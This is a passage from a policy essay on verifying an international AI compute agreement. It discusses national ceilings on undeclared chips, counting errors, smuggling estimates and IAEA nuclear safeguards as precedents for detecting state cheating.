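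If the national ceiling is a margin for counting errors, it doesn't entitle anyone to keep any chips. It applies only to chips that remain unexplained after officials have subtracted every known holding, including small, lawful holdings. The margin should shrink as the records improve.

The number could also trigger an investigation. A country above it may not have broken any rule, but its government would have to answer questions. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what should happen after inspectors detect a violation, and a trigger would settle at least the first step.

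If one number served all three purposes, a country could excuse undeclared chips under whichever meaning suited it. Suppose small owners report 9,000 H100-equivalents and another 6,000 are unexplained. The government could say that the 9,000 are within the allowance and the 6,000 are within the margin. But if the unexplained chips exist and are still in the country, the country has 15,000 undeclared H100-equivalents.

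The trigger must be set carefully, because honest countries will sometimes exceed it by accident. Suppose 50 countries keep honest accounts, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1,000 chips. A trigger at 2,000 unexplained chips would produce about one false alarm a year. If a country were really missing 2,000 chips, inspectors would have a one in two chance of catching it. Raising the trigger to 3,000 would cut false alarms to about one in 15 years, but it would also cut the chance of catching that country to about one in six.

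*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on monitoring datacenters, describes the same dilemma with technical faults. Deterrence weakens if a cheater can pass off suspicious results as malfunctions, but false alarms will destroy the agreement if inspectors treat every fault as a violation. The draft suggests agreeing beforehand on an acceptable fault rate and on a series of increasingly intrusive checks that ends with a finding of error or malice.

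For chips, the government might first have to produce invoices for the missing batch. If the invoices didn't explain the gap, inspectors could visit a random sample of small owners and then ask for short-notice access to particular buildings.

### A small difference between large numbers

Inspectors cannot count undeclared chips directly, so they would have to work out the number from production and trade records. Take a country with these figures, in H100-equivalents:

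2,000,000 made or imported − 150,000 exported − 40,000 destroyed − 1,795,000 declared = 15,000 undeclared

This seems to put the country 5,000 above the ceiling. But if the first figure could be wrong by 1 per cent, or 20,000, the country could have anywhere from zero to 35,000 undeclared H100-equivalents, and 35,000 is more than three times the ceiling. If the error were only 0.1 per cent, the range would be 13,000 to 17,000, and the country would be above the ceiling, provided the other figures were right.

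A 1 per cent error matters more in countries with more chips. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about 14.5 million H100-equivalents, so a 1 per cent error there would be about 145,000. Epoch AI also found that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a country's stock of 2 million H100-equivalents grew at that rate, it would reach about 31 million in three years. Inspectors would then have to count to within 0.03 per cent to keep the error no larger than a ceiling of 10,000.

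Present estimates are far less accurate than that. In most of Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales, the top of the 90 per cent range is about twice the bottom. Epoch AI's *Methodology* calculates from revenue and prices that Nvidia had shipped 2.54 million Blackwell chips by October 2025, and compares this with the 3 million given by Nvidia's chief executive. The difference of 460,000 chips is 46 times the illustrative ceiling, and converting these faster chips into H100-equivalents would make it larger.

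Simple mistakes can be just as large. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that its staff corrected one in April 2026. They had not properly subtracted some of Oracle's chips from those of "other" owners, which overstated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent. An inspectorate would do the same kind of subtraction for every country.

Governments could estimate chip numbers much more accurately than outside researchers, since they can demand factory logs and invoices. The Epoch AI errors therefore show only how inaccurate public estimates are. But official accounts have problems that better arithmetic won't fix.

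Smuggling is the most serious problem. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of computing power had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the computing power in China. If inspectors relied on official import records, and China declared every chip except the smuggled ones, they would calculate that China had no undeclared chips when, by the middle estimate, it had the equivalent of 660,000 H100s.

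Smuggling can also make a country that chips only passed through appear to exceed the ceiling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. If each chip and its share of a server cost roughly $40,000, the $3.2 billion difference would be about 80,000 chips. If Malaysia had recorded these chips when they arrived but not when they left, its accounts would show 80,000 undeclared chips, eight times the ceiling, although they were all in China. Inspectors would therefore have to compare both countries' records before accusing either.

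Scrapped chips create a similar false remainder. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals and expects them to make little difference to the world stock, but they could greatly change a remainder of a few thousand. If owners in the example country had thrown away 20,000 old chips without certificates, those chips would still appear in the records as undeclared.

### What totals from small owners would add

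The example country has 15,000 H100-equivalents that are not at declared sites. Without reports from small owners, inspectors would not know whether to look for 15,000 hidden H100-equivalents or none. If small owners reported 9,000 to their government, only 6,000 would remain unexplained. The government would give inspectors only the total, much as the OPCW receives aggregate national data on chemicals without company names.

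It would help if the government also reported the number of sites. If 3,000 sites hold the 9,000 H100-equivalents, they average three each, as one might expect of small laboratories and firms. If only about 560 sites hold them, nearly all are right at the threshold of 16, perhaps because many owners have two standard servers, or because somebody is splitting up a large project.

The totals would also warn a government that its site threshold was too high. Suppose a year later the country has:

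- 1,500 sites with 4 H100-equivalents, or 6,000 in total;
- 800 sites with 8, or 6,400 in total;
- 200 sites with 16, or 3,200 in total.

These add up to 15,600 undeclared chips, so the country is above the ceiling. The government can get back under it without taking away anybody's chips by requiring every site with 8 or more to declare them. Only the 6,000 chips at the smallest sites would then remain undeclared, but another 1,000 owners would have to file declarations and perhaps admit inspectors.

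A country could therefore adjust its threshold to stay under the ceiling. One with few small owners could keep a threshold of 16, while one with many would have to lower it so that more owners declared their chips. Countries can't meet the one-tonne limit this way, because declaring a Schedule 1 chemical doesn't remove it from the total.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already uses a two-level rule for uranium that is not yet pure enough to make fuel or to enrich. Under its protocol with Lesotho, the government must report separately on each location with more than 10 tonnes of uranium. For other locations with more than 1 tonne, it reports only a national total, and only if that total exceeds 10 tonnes. The government would therefore report eight locations with 1.5 tonnes each as a single figure of 12 tonnes.

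This rule shows that governments will accept anonymous totals for small holdings, at least for a material they do not consider very dangerous. It also exempts the smallest holdings, so twenty locations with 0.9 tonnes each could hold 18 tonnes and report nothing. The rule requires a report but sets no cap, so it is a precedent for the small owners' totals in the chip design but not for the ceiling.

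A version for European countries, the *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* and other states, adds up the smaller locations across all those states. An AI agreement could do the same for close allies. For example, ten governments could share one ceiling of 10,000 undeclared chips, which would prevent them from combining ten separate allowances into 100,000.

As with chemicals, a government running a secret project could leave its own chips out of the total, but reports from foreign manufacturers would provide some check. If those manufacturers had sold 14,000 H100-equivalents to small customers in a country where small owners reported 9,000, inspectors could ask about the 5,000 difference.

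### How nuclear inspectors keep the numbers apart

Nuclear safeguards are a closer precedent than the Chemical Weapons Convention for tolerating some undeclared chips, because nuclear inspectors expect their measurements to leave some material unaccounted for. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972) is the template for safeguards agreements with countries that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. It deals separately with allowances, counting errors and triggers.

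Under paragraph 37, a government can ask the IAEA to exempt small amounts of nuclear material from safeguards, but the exempted total in the country may not exceed fixed limits "at any time". The limit for plutonium and enriched uranium combined is 1 kg.

Enriched uranium contains more than the natural share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The rule adjusts the uranium's weight for its enrichment, which is the percentage that is uranium-235. At 20 per cent enrichment or more, officials multiply the weight by the enrichment, so 2 kg at 50 per cent counts as 1 kg. Below 20 per cent, they multiply it by five times the square of the enrichment, so 20 kg at 10 per cent also counts as 1 kg. This is similar to converting different chips into H100-equivalents. The one-tonne limit on Schedule 1 chemicals has no such conversion.

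The IAEA separately defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during manufacture.

| Material | Most that a state may have exempted | Significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 kg, shared with enriched uranium | 8 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more | 1 kg after weighting, shared with plutonium | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
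| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes, shared with slightly depleted uranium | 10 tonnes |
| Depleted uranium at 0.5 per cent or below | 20 tonnes | 20 tonnes |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 20 tonnes |

The limit for plutonium is an eighth of a significant quantity, but the limits for natural uranium and thorium are each a full significant quantity. This is probably because natural uranium and thorium take longer to make into a weapon. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days, but would need 3 to 12 months with natural uranium or thorium.

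Chips are more like plutonium in this respect, because an owner can use them for forbidden training as soon as they are connected. If negotiators applied the one-eighth ratio to the ceilings that leave 60 days for detection, then under a ban at 10^24 FLOP each country could keep only 60 H100-equivalents undeclared, which is not enough to fill four sites. Under a ban at 10^27 FLOP, each country could keep 60,000.

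The IAEA knows about exempted nuclear material because a government has to ask it for the exemption. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Exemption from IAEA safeguards* lets only the government make this request, not the owner. The protocol for European countries also requires reports on the quantity, use and location of exempted material. Paragraph 37 therefore supports lighter rules for small owners of chips, but not excusing them from all reporting.

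To account for counting errors, IAEA inspectors compare the amount of nuclear material that the records show for each accounting area with the amount they measure. They call the difference "material unaccounted for", and the IAEA must state its limits of accuracy. An inspectorate for chips could do the same and report, for example, "6,000 unexplained, plus or minus 2,000", since giving only the 6,000 would imply more certainty than the records allow.

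If a government believes that an unusual incident may have caused a loss of nuclear material above the limit set in its detailed arrangements with the IAEA, it must report this without delay. The IAEA can then make a special inspection to check the report. It can also make one if the government's explanations and the routine visits have not given it enough information. This second trigger doesn't require any set amount of material to be missing, so a government can't avoid questions by keeping losses just below the limit.

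The significant quantity, unlike these three numbers, is a goal for detection. The IAEA plans inspections at a plant so that it can conclude that nobody has diverted a significant quantity during the accounting period. A government that diverts 7 kg of plutonium to a weapons programme has still broken its agreement, although inspectors may be less likely to catch it. An AI agreement could set a similar goal, such as a 90 per cent chance of noticing within 60 days that 5,000 H100-equivalents had gone missing, while still banning anyone from hiding a smaller number.

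### Would an allowance license cheating?

A critic could object that under this design, governments would know exactly how many chips they can hide. A country with a ceiling of 10,000 chips would hold all 10,000 in government buildings, in groups of 16, ready for a secret training run. If the agreement also tolerated 2,000 unexplained chips, the country would use that allowance too.

One reply is that adding a national ceiling to a site threshold can only reduce the number of undeclared chips a government may keep. The ceiling also wouldn't change the ban on training runs above the training limit. Such a run would break the agreement even if all its chips came from lawful small sites.

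The danger from the counting margin is harder to dismiss, because nuclear inspectors know it well. The IAEA's list of ways to conceal a theft includes "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for). A plant that processes 800 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent has an uncertainty of 8 kg, which is one significant quantity. Somebody could remove a little at a time, which the IAEA calls protracted diversion, and let inspectors attribute the loss to measurement error.

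A government could do the same with chips. If inspectors allowed a margin of 2,000 unexplained H100-equivalents a year and reset the count each year, the government could hide 1,900 every year and have 9,500 after five years. Inspectors should therefore carry unexplained chips forward and apply the margin to the running total. Honest errors should partly cancel out over time, but if a government is hiding chips, the total will rise every year.

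Inspectors can deter cheating without catching every missing chip. The draft on low-trust verification cites the principle that a covert cheater is deterred when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. If a government would lose 20 times what it hoped to gain, a chance of detection above 5 per cent would be enough. Nobody knows the real ratio, and a government that thought a secret model would give it a decisive advantage might accept a very high chance of being caught.

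The objection therefore holds for high ceilings. Under a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a government could use an allowance of 10,000 undeclared chips to complete a forbidden run in three days, and no accounting rule would make that safe. Negotiators would have to choose a much lower ceiling or require small owners to declare their chips too.

### Is a ceiling that nobody can measure empty?

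The opposite objection is that low ceilings are meaningless. A 1 per cent error in counting the United States' stock is 145,000 H100-equivalents, so inspectors cannot tell whether the country has 500 undeclared H100-equivalents or 50,000. A government could agree to such a ceiling knowing that nobody could prove a breach.

But a ceiling can be useful even if inspectors could never calculate the total from the national accounts, because evidence of a breach can come from other sources. Suppose an employee leaks a purchasing list that shows 700 government offices with 16 H100-equivalents each. With only a site threshold, every office is within the rules, and other governments would have to prove that somebody planned to link the chips. If there is also a national ceiling of 10,000, the list is enough to prove a violation, because the offices hold 11,200 in total.

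Accounts could also become much more accurate for new chips than for old ones. Plutonium in a processing plant is a powder or a liquid, so measuring it always involves some error. Chips with serial numbers can be counted one by one, so if inspectors kept a separate account for chips registered at the factory, its margin of error could be close to zero. Inspectors would still have to test a sample of the chips, because an owner could replace a missing chip with a dummy. The IAEA warns that states might do the same with nuclear fuel.

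The account for old chips would need a large margin at first. Epoch AI thinks Nvidia's AI chips typically last 3 to 6 years, so the governments could reduce this margin each year and remove it after about six. Until then, they could apply the 10,000 ceiling only to holdings they can document, and treat the unexplained remainder as a reason to investigate rather than proof of a breach.

Even perfect accounts would miss chips that were never entered in them, such as smuggled chips or those made in a secret factory. Early nuclear safeguards had the same weakness, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections of its declared sites. The stronger safeguards that followed require governments to report more and make it politically easier for inspectors to visit suspicious places. Baker found no known major failure of these safeguards.

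The objection still holds for a ceiling of 480 H100-equivalents, which a ban at 10^24 FLOP would require on the assumptions above. In a country with 2 million H100-equivalents, that is 0.024 per cent of the stock. Leaked documents might occasionally reveal a breach, but inspectors could not confirm compliance. A ban at 10^27 FLOP would allow a ceiling of 480,000. The same country could then be wrong about a fifth of its chips and inspectors could still tell that it was within the limit, provided smugglers had not brought in many more.
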